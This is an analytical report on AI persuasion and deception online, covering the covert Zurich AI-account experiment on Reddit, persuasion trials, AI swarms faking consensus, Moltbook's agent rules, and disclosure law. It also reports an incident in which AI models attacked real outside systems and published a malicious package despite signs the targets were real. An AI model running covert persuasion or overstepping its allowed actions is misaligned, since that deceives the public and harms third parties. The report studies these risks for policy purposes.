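According to the draft, members never raised the concern that AI had written the comments, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the accounts fooled everyone. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to assure members that discussing the fake accounts there wouldn't break the forum's Rule 3, so people with suspicions may ordinarily have kept quiet. Reddit had also caught many of the accounts in some way. Only 13 were still active when the moderators published their list, so Reddit had by then removed about 20 for violating its terms. The company didn't know about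 the experiment, so it must have had other reasons for removing them.

### Why the researchers did not publish

The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologized. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify the breach and that telling people about the AI would have made the study "unfeasible". The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They pointed out that OpenAI had recently tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented.

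The university's ethics committee called the project "exceptionally challenging" before it began, according to a spokesperson quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The committee advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. The moderators say that the committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the team switched to personalized ones without consulting it again. In the prompt for profiling users, the team falsely told the model that those users had given informed consent.

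The team initially planned to publish. The committee issued the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal and the insights important. It told the moderators that it had no legal power to stop publication. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the remaining accounts and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they apologized for the discomfort and permanently stopped using the data.

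Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asks in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) whether people on the forum will still trust that they aren't talking to bots, and whether the forum can do its job if they don't. The number of deltas doesn't measure the harm she worries about, which would fall mostly on later conversations between people.

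### What a delta measures

A delta shows that someone chose to say publicly that a comment had affected their view, but not how large the effect was. In the draft's example, a person who wants higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects awards a delta to a commenter for raising "factors that I previously ignored", without saying that the proposal was wrong. On a forum for changing minds, a delta can also be a courtesy to someone who argued well. The draft includes no follow-up a week or a month later, so everyone who changed their mind may have since returned to their earlier view.

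People who post on r/ChangeMyView have also asked for counterarguments. Readers of the same comment under a news story would not have asked for any, and would have no delta to award if it changed their minds.

The comparison with human commenters also has problems. The team randomly assigned posts to its three AI conditions but not to human commenters, who chose which posts to answer. It also compared AI replies that had each been selected from 16 candidates with the average top-level human comment, including hasty ones. The percentile ranking is a fairer comparison because it uses people who had posted at least 30 comments in a year, though they, like the other human commenters, were posting their first attempts.

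The researchers then discarded every post that was later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. Deletion can depend on how the discussion went, so the remaining posts may be unusually favorable to the AI replies. If the three groups were about equal in size, roughly 70 replies earned a delta. If none of the deleted posts produced one, the overall rate would be 70 ÷ 1,061, or 6.6%, which is still more than twice the human baseline but well below 18%. The researchers don't say whether they treated deleted posts in the baseline the same way.

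The experiment is decent evidence that AI accounts with false identities can win public concessions from people who invite an argument. It provides little evidence about persuasion on the subject of AI, because the posts covered whatever members wanted to debate, including public transit and supermarket chicken.

### Do people see the posts?

Agents' posts can mislead the public about AI only if people see them, misjudge where they came from, change their minds and keep their new beliefs. Researchers have studied each of these steps separately, usually with topics other than AI.

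The best recent evidence on exposure comes from a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot they had built. Unlike the Reddit users, the participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups for eight more weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

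The stealth chatbot shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have moved about 21% of people toward the side being argued. The stealth chatbot would have moved about 1%, which is too little to distinguish from no effect.

Much of the difference was due to exposure. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic. Exposure was even lower before the researchers added suggested conversation topics and an economics story to the site.

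Rarity doesn't explain everything. Being in the stealth group raised the chance of getting at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share estimates the effect on those who actually got one because of the instructions:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This is still only about a fifth of 0.36. A passing remark probably persuades less than a full discussion. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 per open conversation. A post on X is more like a passing remark than a full discussion.

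Social platforms have the same bottleneck. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content. The posts about data centers that Linvill found got no engagement. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a US campaign that used chatbots to text voters before the 2026 midterms. Only 1.7% replied, and at most a fifth of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is at most about three in every thousand voters texted.

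Some material did reach many people, including the Moltbook screenshots that Karpathy shared and news stories about covert campaigns whose original posts almost nobody had read.

### Do people misjudge the source?

People are very bad at recognizing AI teammates in a text chat, according to Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*. They put 786 people into small groups for tasks such as creative writing and ethical dilemmas, without telling them that some teammates were AI agents. Afterward, participants judged whether each teammate was human or AI, making 1,572 judgments in all.

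They called 31.7% of the AI agents AI, but they also called 27.6% of the humans AI. The difference was too small to establish that they could tell the two apart. Taken at face value, these rates make a verdict of "AI" about 1.15 times as likely for an AI agent as for a human. Hearing that verdict should raise someone's estimate that an account is AI from 50% to about 53%. This suggests that a Reddit reply calling an account a bot is weak evidence that it is one.

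A computer classifier could separate the agents from the people with high accuracy, so the conversations did contain useful clues. But participants relied on other clues, such as how quickly a teammate answered and how fluent or scripted the messages seemed. They also trusted agents that supported their ideas more than agents that contradicted them, giving average ratings of 5.57 and 4.87 on a seven-point scale. Real humans averaged 5.47.

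These were brief encounters between strangers, with no profile or posting history to inspect, so the results don't apply directly to Reddit or X. The participants also weren't discussing AI. But the study makes it less surprising that no one on r/changemyview spoke up about the AI accounts.

AI can persuade people without misleading them about the source. Velez and colleagues' participants knew they were arguing with a chatbot, and it still persuaded them. The source matters more when a post relies on personal experience, like the invented rape survivor's, or on how many people seem to agree.

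### Do they change their minds, and for how long?

Language models are very persuasive once a conversation starts. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes the largest trial, in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 models. The conversations moved their opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. They were 41% to 52% more effective than single written messages, so a message resembling an ordinary post might move opinions by about 7 points. Models that included more facts were more persuasive, but tailoring arguments to the person had little effect, much as in the Reddit experiment.

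Newer models can be more persuasive than human experts. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and world-championship debaters in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and in a separate test they were nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, experts who had practiced against it could match it. An agent writing a two-sentence comment on someone else's post would lose most of that advantage.

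Another trial, by Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, also found substantial influence when 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with six models.

Some of the effect of talking to a chatbot lasts for weeks. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that about a third of the effect of conversations about candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections remained more than a month later. Velez and colleagues ran a side experiment in which a chatbot gave people a favorable view of social media. The initial shift was 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained after three weeks. Both results come from conversations that researchers arranged, and the effect of a post that someone scrolls past may fade sooner.

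A rough calculation shows how much depends on reach. Suppose a platform has a million users and 1% of them read a misleading post about AI. If it moves those readers by 7 points and a third of the shift lasts, the average lasting change across the platform is

0.01 × 7 × ⅓ ≈ 0.02 points

If half of the users see the post, the result is about 1.2 points, fifty times as much as in the other case. The figures of 7 and one-third come from different trials, neither of which concerned AI, so only the comparison between the two cases is meaningful.

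None of these trials was designed to measure beliefs about what AI is or does. The closest topic was basic income, which AI developers discuss as a response to job losses, but opinions on it are about government policy. Beliefs about AI might be easier to change, since many people have thought little about machine consciousness. In the trials, a model argued for a position, whereas readers take an agent's post about its inner life as an example of what machines do when left alone. If a person wrote the post, any argument in it may still hold, but the post is worthless as an example of machine behavior.

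### The warning about AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that many accounts together might influence people in ways that a single chatbot can't. *Science* published the policy article in January 2026. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying their wording. The agents also adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. The staff behind the data-center comics worked in a much simpler way.

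The main danger they describe is false consensus. A swarm could post the same idea in many communities, in each one's style, and add likes to make it look popular. People who think the accounts are independent would give them too much weight, as with the twenty accounts praising Larkspur's model. Andrea Baronchelli, one of the 22 authors, calls this a shift "from persuasion to the manipulation of perceived social norms" in *AI swarms could fake public consensus*, published by City St George's.

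The persuasion trials can't confirm or refute this, because each participant talked with one persuader at a time. A direct test would show everyone the same arguments about, say, whether a chatbot can suffer, and vary only how many different people seemed to be making them. It would then need to ask participants both what they believe and what they think most people believe. A swarm could greatly change the second answer without affecting the first, and that might be enough to stop someone from voicing an opinion that seems unpopular.

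Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional. They acknowledge that the Russian operation of 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and they attribute this partly to the limits of human labor, which AI could remove. But cheaper labor doesn't remove the cost of reaching people. Simon cites an estimate that, with this cost included, AI persuasion would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is much smaller than the drop in the cost of writing text.

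Skeptics also point to the lack of visible results. Tadepalli notes that foreign operations using ChatGPT have rarely found an audience, and that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the 2026 midterms while polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. The election is weak evidence because polls miss for many reasons, Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, and most of the advertisements were not conversations. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks the laboratory results probably don't carry over to the real world, but stresses how hard it is to know.

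The argument about exposure also applies to swarms, since people can't be misled by a consensus they never see. But unlike a lone chatbot, a swarm may be able to create its own exposure, if its agents' likes and replies push a post up a ranked feed. No one yet knows whether a swarm can do this before the platform notices, and most of the failed campaigns that skeptics cite were too crude to settle the question.

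Chatbots can also spread posts to people who never visit the forum. A chatbot that searches the web may retrieve a post and repeat it within hours. Posts can also influence a model through training, but this is slower, and a claim probably has to appear many times before the model reproduces it. Schroeder and colleagues call deliberate attempts to plant claims in training data "LLM grooming". They cite the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit, apparently to feed the crawlers that collect training data. This is evidence of the operators' intent, but it doesn't show how often models repeat their stories. Reddit is also a plausible route because, as Retraction Watch notes, OpenAI has an agreement to train its models on Reddit content. A chatbot's answer can make the original deception harder to notice, because it may summarize posts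 from twenty accounts run by one contractor as "many users report" without giving usernames that a reader could check.

### Overrating machines and dismissing real incidents

Staged posts can lead people to two opposite mistakes. One is believing that machines act more independently than they do. Someone who saw the posts on Moltbook calling for secret languages could reasonably conclude that AI agents were already conspiring if they never learned that two of the posts came from accounts owned by people marketing messaging apps.

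Some people did react in roughly this way. Holtz mentions observers who saw Moltbook as a possible "liftoff" moment for agents, and Li takes the public reaction as evidence that people readily attribute consciousness to generated text. Li's other example, the rise of the MOLT token, shows less than Li suggests, because a trader can buy the token expecting others to get excited without believing that an agent is sentient. The people who posted about the site were also self-selected, and some, like Karpathy, changed their minds within days.

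None of this evidence isolates Moltbook's effect on public beliefs about AI. Polls on machine consciousness or AI risk taken before and after the launch couldn't isolate it alone either, because other AI news arrived in the same weeks and people who followed the site closely were probably already more interested in AI. A better method would be an experiment in which researchers show randomly chosen people a staged screenshot, later tell half of them that a person was behind it, and compare both groups with people who saw neither the screenshot nor the correction.

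Such an experiment should also test for the opposite mistake, dismissing real stories after learning that some were fake. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may even welcome exposure, because it spreads confusion and lets people discredit genuine users by calling them bots. A participant who had just learned that the screenshot was staged could read a well-documented report of an AI incident and rate how likely it was to be true.

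In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told the setting was a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

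People assigned the tasks and accidentally opened the connection, but the models carried on despite evidence that they were attacking somebody's real system. A reader who believed the Moltbook screenshots might think the models had planned an escape, while one who remembers that the screenshots were staged might call this another stunt.

When a story is exposed as fake, people should be more doubtful of stories from similar sources, such as the next anonymous screenshot of a bot demanding privacy. The exposure has much less bearing on a company's account of what its own models did in its own tests, which rests on different evidence and damages the company if true. Readers still have to rely on Anthropic's judgment about why the models behaved as they did, but the Moltbook hoaxes give no reason to doubt that the break-ins happened.

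## Platform rules for agents and their owners

Platforms decide which accounts may post, how often, and what an owner has to prove first. Moltbook changed its rules six times in its first five weeks. Its agents download those rules as text files, so researchers could compare what the agents did before and after each change. Reddit and other sites built for people have a harder task because they want to keep their human users and can't give them a checklist.

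### What Moltbook checks

An owner claims an agent on Moltbook by posting a tweet. The tweet shows that whoever controls the X account has the agent's claim link, but not that a model writes the agent's posts or that the person behind the account has no other X accounts. Most agents were still unclaimed on June 6, 2026, when Moltbook's front page listed 2,895,874 registered agents and 206,839 "human-verified" ones, or about one in fourteen.

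The smaller number is a better guide to the site's size. De Marzo and colleagues put the number of active agents at about 185,000 in the October revision of their paper, though these may not be the same accounts as the verified ones.

In February Moltbook added a reverse CAPTCHA. When an agent submits a post, the site returns a lobster-themed math problem in garbled text and allows little time for an answer. Models can read such text much faster than people can. But a person posing as an agent can use a script that gets the answer from a model, submits it, and publishes whatever the person typed. Solving the puzzle therefore proves only that the poster had access to a model at the time. Reece Rogers of Wired, who posed as a bot with ChatGPT's help, would only have needed to ask it to solve the puzzle as well.

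Zerhoudi and colleagues date the puzzle to February 25 and conclude that it failed to reduce spam. In the following week, posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. However, the same update also relaxed Moltbook's rules on following other agents. The date is also doubtful, because news coverage described the puzzle on February 18 and 60.3% of posts in the "before" week were already marked "verified".

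The spam figures may also understate how well the verification puzzle worked. By the paper's percentages, verified posts rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day, while posts still waiting for verification rose from about 3,500 to 21,100. If waiting posts stayed hidden, as described in the instructions, the puzzle kept most of the surge off the site. But the researchers could still download those posts, so perhaps agents could read them too.

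### Meta's purchase and the new terms

Meta bought Moltbook on March 10, 2026, for an undisclosed price and hired its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, as Fortune (2026) reported. Meta executive Vishal Shah praised the site in an internal post for creating "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners", according to TechRound. The registry tied agents to X accounts, which don't have to show anybody's real name, so Shah's description overstates what it contained.

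New terms of service for Moltbook followed within days. They make owners "solely responsible" for what their agents do or fail to do and warn users not to rely on the agents' posts for facts, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. Digital Today adds that the terms give agents no legal rights and set a minimum age of 13. One X user reported that Moltbook had also canceled every agent's key and required owners to accept the terms and pass a human check to get a new one.

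Making an agent's owner responsible is useful only if others can find the owner. MJ Rathbun's operator did not come forward until six days after the attack on Shambaugh, and then did so anonymously. A clause like Moltbook's would not have changed that. An X account opened just to register an agent does little more to help an injured party identify the owner.

The word "solely" is also hard to defend because Moltbook writes part of each agent's instructions. If an agent does harm while following a step in Moltbook's own checklist, the terms hold its owner responsible, even if the owner never read the checklist. The same applies if the agent obeyed text that a stranger planted in the feed. Such a clause protects Meta more reliably than it protects anyone an agent harms.

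### Counting owners instead of agents

In the database that Wiz inspected, 17,000 owners had 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each. If all of an owner's agents upvoted the same post, 880 upvotes would represent about ten average owners rather than 880 independent opinions.

Counting votes by owner instead of by agent can also reverse a ranking. Suppose three owners each run 100 agents that all upvote a manifesto, while 40 owners each run one agent that upvotes a bug report. The manifesto wins 300 to 40 if every agent gets a vote, but the bug report wins 40 to 3 if every owner gets one.

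The factor of 88 applies to registrations, and most registered agents did nothing. Li found 55,932 accounts that had posted by February 10, or about three per owner if the number of owners had not grown by then. Counting the accounts that post is therefore much less misleading than counting registrations. Votes could be distorted by any amount, even by more than a factor of 88, because an agent can vote without ever posting.

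A rule of one vote per owner would have removed the advantage of registering agents in bulk, but only if the list of owners was accurate. An operator with 100 spare X accounts would be listed as 100 owners and still get 100 votes.

### Checklists and enforced limits

Moltbook's skill file describes the site in general terms, and its heartbeat file is a checklist that agents fetch and carry out on each visit. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files and concluded that agents ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until it became an explicit step in the checklist.

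The best evidence for this concerns how often agents post. On February 5 Moltbook shortened the interval between agents' visits from four hours to 30 minutes, which may be why Li's most regular accounts posted more often than a four-hour timer would allow. Agents then posted so much that the share of posts receiving any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%. Around March 1 a redesigned checklist included an instruction not to post "just because it's been a while", and posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day.

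Other steps in the redesign had much less effect. One told agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with one fell slightly. Another made replying to comments on their own posts the agents' first priority, yet post authors took part in 12.7% of threads, compared with 13.1% before. The researchers had only four days of data after the change, so a slower effect is possible. So far, there is good evidence that a checklist can change how much agents post, but only weak evidence that it can make them more sociable.

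On February 14 Moltbook added a sentence to its skill file forbidding cryptocurrency promotion in m/general, and such posts fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. Zerhoudi and colleagues count this rule as a success, but their paper's percentages imply that all other posts in m/general fell by about 79% over the same period, so the ban explains little of the drop.

From February 8, a new agent could make at most 3 posts and 20 comments in its first 24 hours. The average number of first-day actions per agent fell by 88%, from 32.91 to 3.96. The limit probably caused some of that drop, but comments were also falling sharply across the whole site that week. Average first-day posts barely changed, from 3.78 to 3.57, which was still above the limit of 3. Limiting each agent also achieves little if an owner can register more of them. The number of new agents rose from 24,478 to 68,629, so their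 total first-day posts rose from about 93,000 to 245,000.

If moderators of an agent-only forum want agents to check a source before posting, or to mark the posts their owners asked for, the request belongs in the checklist as a numbered step. Agents that follow the file will then see it on their next visit. A person using an agent's key by hand won't see it, and neither will a script that never reads the file, so the site's own software has to enforce any limit that matters.

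Moltbook apparently failed to enforce its own comment limits. Since January 31, its instructions had allowed each agent 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart. Five days later, EnronEnjoyer alone posted roughly 46,000.

### Name tags and human checks on Reddit

On March 25, 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, published a policy under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". According to PPC Land (2026), the policy lets developers register permitted bots, which then carry an "App" label. Reddit may ask an unregistered account that shows signs of automation to prove that a human is behind it, and may restrict the account if it fails. Huffman said such checks would be rare. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), the labels began appearing on account profiles on March 31.

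A later clarification of Reddit's Rule 8, "Don't break the site", explicitly covers agents. Reddit counts AI agents as apps, which must register and identify themselves. It permits a single labeled account that posts automatically, but forbids using scripts or AI to create accounts, which would let one operator look like many people.

Reddit itself does not restrict AI-generated text when a person posts it. In an interview quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*, Huffman said the question was "is there actually a human using Reddit right now", whatever tools they use. Individual communities can be stricter, as r/changemyview was. Unlike Reddit, Wikipedia restricted generated text regardless of who submits it.

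X has had "good bot" tags for longer, as TechSpot mentions. When the company, then called Twitter, introduced them in 2022, the tag showed that an account was automated and gave the handle of whoever managed it. But operators applied the tag themselves, and those running a covert network had no reason to. Meta has long required people on Facebook to use their everyday names, and it removes networks for coordinated inauthentic behavior, a term it popularized. On Moltbook, which Meta also owns, people can identify themselves with just an X handle.

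Reddit removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day. In July it announced that its systems were also catching about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day and, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, revoking nearly two million inauthentic votes. Reddit users wrote 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, or about 12 million a day, so the spam it caught equals about 0.2% of that volume. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that was most of the spam or a small part of it.

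Reddit also said that users were seeing 20% less spam, but press accounts disagree on the baseline. Engadget compares the first quarter of 2026 with the previous three months, while The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) compares it with the same quarter a year earlier.

### How much bots had to do with Digg's closure

Digg, a link-sharing site popular in the 2000s, opened a new public version in January 2026 and closed it two months later. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, put much of the blame on automated accounts. In Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), he wrote that spammers had noticed within hours that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. The site ranked links by votes, and Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company could no longer trust that votes and comments were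 real.

Bots plausibly hurt Digg more than they would hurt Reddit. A hundred false votes can put a link at the top of a new site where popular posts get fifty, but would have little effect on a site where popular posts get five thousand.

But Mezzell gives a second cause in the letter, admitting that Digg had underestimated people's loyalty to their existing communities, as quoted in disassociated's *AI spam, the latter day internet, force digg.com offline for now* (2026). In its own post on X that day, quoted by Daily Dot, Digg blamed only a failure to find "the right product-market fit". A company that is laying off staff has some reason to blame outsiders, and the public accounts of the closure include no count of bots or false votes. Bots probably made a struggling site worse, but they don't explain why so few people moved there. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate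 AI news* describes a successor with a different purpose.

### Four tools and three kinds of deception

Platforms mostly rely on posting limits, owner verification, proof that a person holds the account, and removal. How useful these measures are depends heavily on the kind of deception they face.

| Tool | Staged post on an agent forum | Bot farm | Paid human campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting limits | No effect on a single post | Strong if the site enforces them per owner | Weak, because staff post at human speed |
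| Owner verification | Doesn't stop it, but may expose a motive | Works until the operator opens spare accounts | Identifies account holders, not clients |
| Proof of a person | None, since a person did write it | Strong if each person gets one account | Reduces each worker to one identity |
| Removal | Comes after the screenshots | Good once the platform finds the accounts | Requires evidence of hidden links |

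The post that impressed Karpathy came from a human pretending to be a bot, and none of the four tools would have kept it off Moltbook. A public link between agent and owner is still useful because it helps outsiders like Stewart ask what the owner is selling, but the link can also point to the wrong person. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* states that people staged the secret-language post by exploiting the site's security holes. Stewart's tracing doesn't establish that. But if an intruder posted with somebody else's key, readers would blame the verified owner, and the new terms would hold that owner responsible.

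Limits work much better against the four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments on Moltbook, nearly all in one day. A limit of 100 comments a day per account would have held them to 400 that day. Posting the original number in a day would have taken 1,314 accounts, which would have been easy to create on a site where one agent could register a million. If the limit applied to each owner instead, the operator would need 1,314 X accounts, and if it applied to each proven person, 1,314 people.

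Suspending accounts seems to have worked well against the posts about data centers, since X probably did so before the accounts had an audience. Bans by AI providers take away a writing tool but leave the accounts in place.

Campaigns with real staff are the hardest to stop. If 50 employees run ten false identities each, a rule of one account per person would cut 500 accounts to 50, but the remaining 50 would pass every check, and their credentials would not reveal who pays them. The same is true of the marketers who, according to The Star, plant posts on Reddit in the hope that chatbots will repeat them as genuine opinion.

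Passing a check for human presence doesn't prove that a human runs the account. The Zurich experiment's accounts ran on software, but a team member could have touched a fingerprint sensor whenever Reddit asked. Reddit's registration rule would have covered the experiment better, but only if the team had obeyed it, and the team had already broken a rule against AI comments.

### Anonymity and access

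Reddit users objected to human checks as soon as Huffman announced them. PPC Land reports that several threatened to leave if Reddit ever required identification. One said she lost her Instagram account after the platform wrongly flagged her as a bot, and had not recovered it even after providing videos of herself. Bot detectors do flag real people, so this will happen to some Reddit users too.

Huffman's plan to use other users' accusations as a signal adds to the risk. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, participants labeled human teammates as AI almost as often as they did AI agents. Hostile users could also report people with unpopular views to force them through a check. Huffman's post didn't include a specific safeguard against this.

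On privacy, Huffman says Reddit wants to confirm "a person behind the account, not who that person is". A passkey, such as a fingerprint or face check on the user's own phone, reveals no name, but it can't show that two accounts belong to different people, because one person can approve both. A government ID could show this but exposes the most personal information. Huffman called it "the least secure, least private, and least preferred" option, to be used only where the law requires it, as in Britain and Australia.

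Supporters of privacy-preserving credentials say a site can count people without identifying them. A person proves once to an outside issuer that they are a unique human, for example with an eye scan. Their phone then stores a secret and uses it to compute a different code for each site. Reddit would always get the same code from the same person, so it could refuse a second account. The code would not contain the person's name or match the code any other site received. Huffman's example is World ID, and Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* quotes him praising systems in which "account information, usage data, and identity never mix".

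This is a good answer to the fear that Reddit would build a list of names, but a weaker one for people who don't want to give any company an eye scan or who have no suitable phone. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, a leading maker of AI agents, also co-founded the company behind World ID, so he has a stake in selling proof that a user is human.

People can also rent out their credentials. At a hypothetical $20 each, renting credentials for 400 accounts, about as many as defended Nvidia, would cost $8,000. A well-funded campaign could afford that, but a spammer who earns a few cents per account could not. One Reddit moderator made the same argument for stricter account rules: "Increase the $ cost of bot farming to reduce bot farms."

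Reddit has argued against compulsory checks. It is asking Australia's High Court to review a law that bars under-16s from social media, partly because the law forces "intrusive and potentially insecure" verification on adults. The company would prefer phones or app stores to check ages, so that people don't have to prove theirs to each site. Reddit's own checks that users are human apply only to suspicious accounts, though people wrongly suspected would still face them.

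Reddit will also soon become harder to read without an account. On October 29, 2026, Huffman announced that the site would become a "primarily logged-in experience" (McKay, 2026, *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon*). He said Reddit needs personalization to work at its present size, and Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026) lists unauthorized scraping and automated traffic as a key reason. The change may slow companies that copy posts in bulk, but operators who plant posts already have accounts, because posting on Reddit has always required one. The new barrier affects people without accounts, including anyone who follows a link to check whether a quoted post exists and who wrote it.

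## Disclosure laws and AI labels

Platform rules bind only the accounts on one site, while a disclosure law can apply wherever a post appears. How much it helps readers depends on which fact it makes somebody reveal. A disclosure about a post can concern:

- its origin (a machine wrote this)
- its operator (this person or company runs the machine)
- its instructions (this is what the operator told the machine to do)

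Disclosing that a post came from an AI doesn't reveal who operates the AI or what instructions it was given. The Wikipedia agent Tom disclosed its origin and then its supposed operator, but readers learned about its instructions only weeks later. In the invented Larkspur case, an origin label on the nineteen machine-written posts would be accurate, yet readers could still think that nineteen happy programmers had each used a chatbot to tidy their wording. They would need the contractor's name to know how many separate sources the posts had.

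Most disclosure rules cover origin alone. The European Union has gone a little further for agents, though only in non-binding guidance.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and Article 50 contains its transparency duties. Some fall on providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name. Others fall on deployers, who use a system under their own authority. Three of the four duties matter for posts:

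| Duty | Who must comply | Main exceptions | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform people that they are interacting with an AI system | Provider | The interaction is obviously with an AI | August 2, 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, audio and video | Provider | Standard editing and minor changes | August 2, 2026, or December 2 for systems already on the market |
| Label deepfakes, and text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | For text, human review plus editorial responsibility | August 2, 2026 |

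All three duties also have exceptions for law enforcement, and all now apply in full. The EU amended the Act in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to *You talkin to me*, a guide by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the only extension within Article 50 was an extra four months for marking, which ended on December 2. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026).

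The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code for companies on June 10. Independent experts drafted the code. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission and the AI Board, where member states are represented, have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Google has signed it. Because the code covers marking and labeling, it mainly helps readers tell where content came from.

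Agents also like and share posts, and the law's requirements for those actions are less clear. *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, which the research group GovAI wrote before the code and the final guidelines came out, warned that people could mistake synthetic likes for human opinion, but found it unclear whether companies had to label such actions. A swarm used to fake a consensus would rely heavily on likes, which have no text to carry a label.

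Article 50 itself requires only that people learn they are dealing with AI. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". Naming that person would be operator disclosure, and it would help readers of agents' posts considerably. Under the same guidelines, a provider that can't predict whom an agent will meet should build and instruct the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to meet a person.

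But the demand has a weak legal basis. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means. A provider could argue that the article never mentions an operator. The guidelines' status was also unsettled for a while, because the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed formal adoption until every translation was ready. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on November 5, describes the guidelines as adopted and lists every official EU language except Romanian.

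### Would Article 50 have reached the cases?

The famous Moltbook posts, the data-center comics and MJ Rathbun's attack all came before August 2026, so the law could apply only to similar incidents from then on.

If a person types a post and publishes it under an agent's name, Article 50 requires no disclosure, because no AI system produced the text. If the person tells a model to write the post, the text is AI-generated, but a label would only confirm what Moltbook's readers already assume. The duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system probably doesn't apply, because the guidelines define interaction as a two-way exchange and people on Moltbook are only allowed to watch. Hosting agents' posts does not by itself make Meta, which owns Moltbook, a deployer of other people's agents.

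The data-center campaign is a harder case. ChatGPT was interacting with the campaign's staff, not with readers, and the guidelines exclude output that another person passes on. The labeling duty is more likely to apply, because electricity prices are a matter of public interest and the guidelines count opinions as well as facts as information for the public. Staff who only read a comment before posting it would not qualify for the human-review exception, which requires fact-checking and a publicly identifiable person with editorial responsibility. The comic strips are probably not deepfakes, since nobody would mistake them for photographs.

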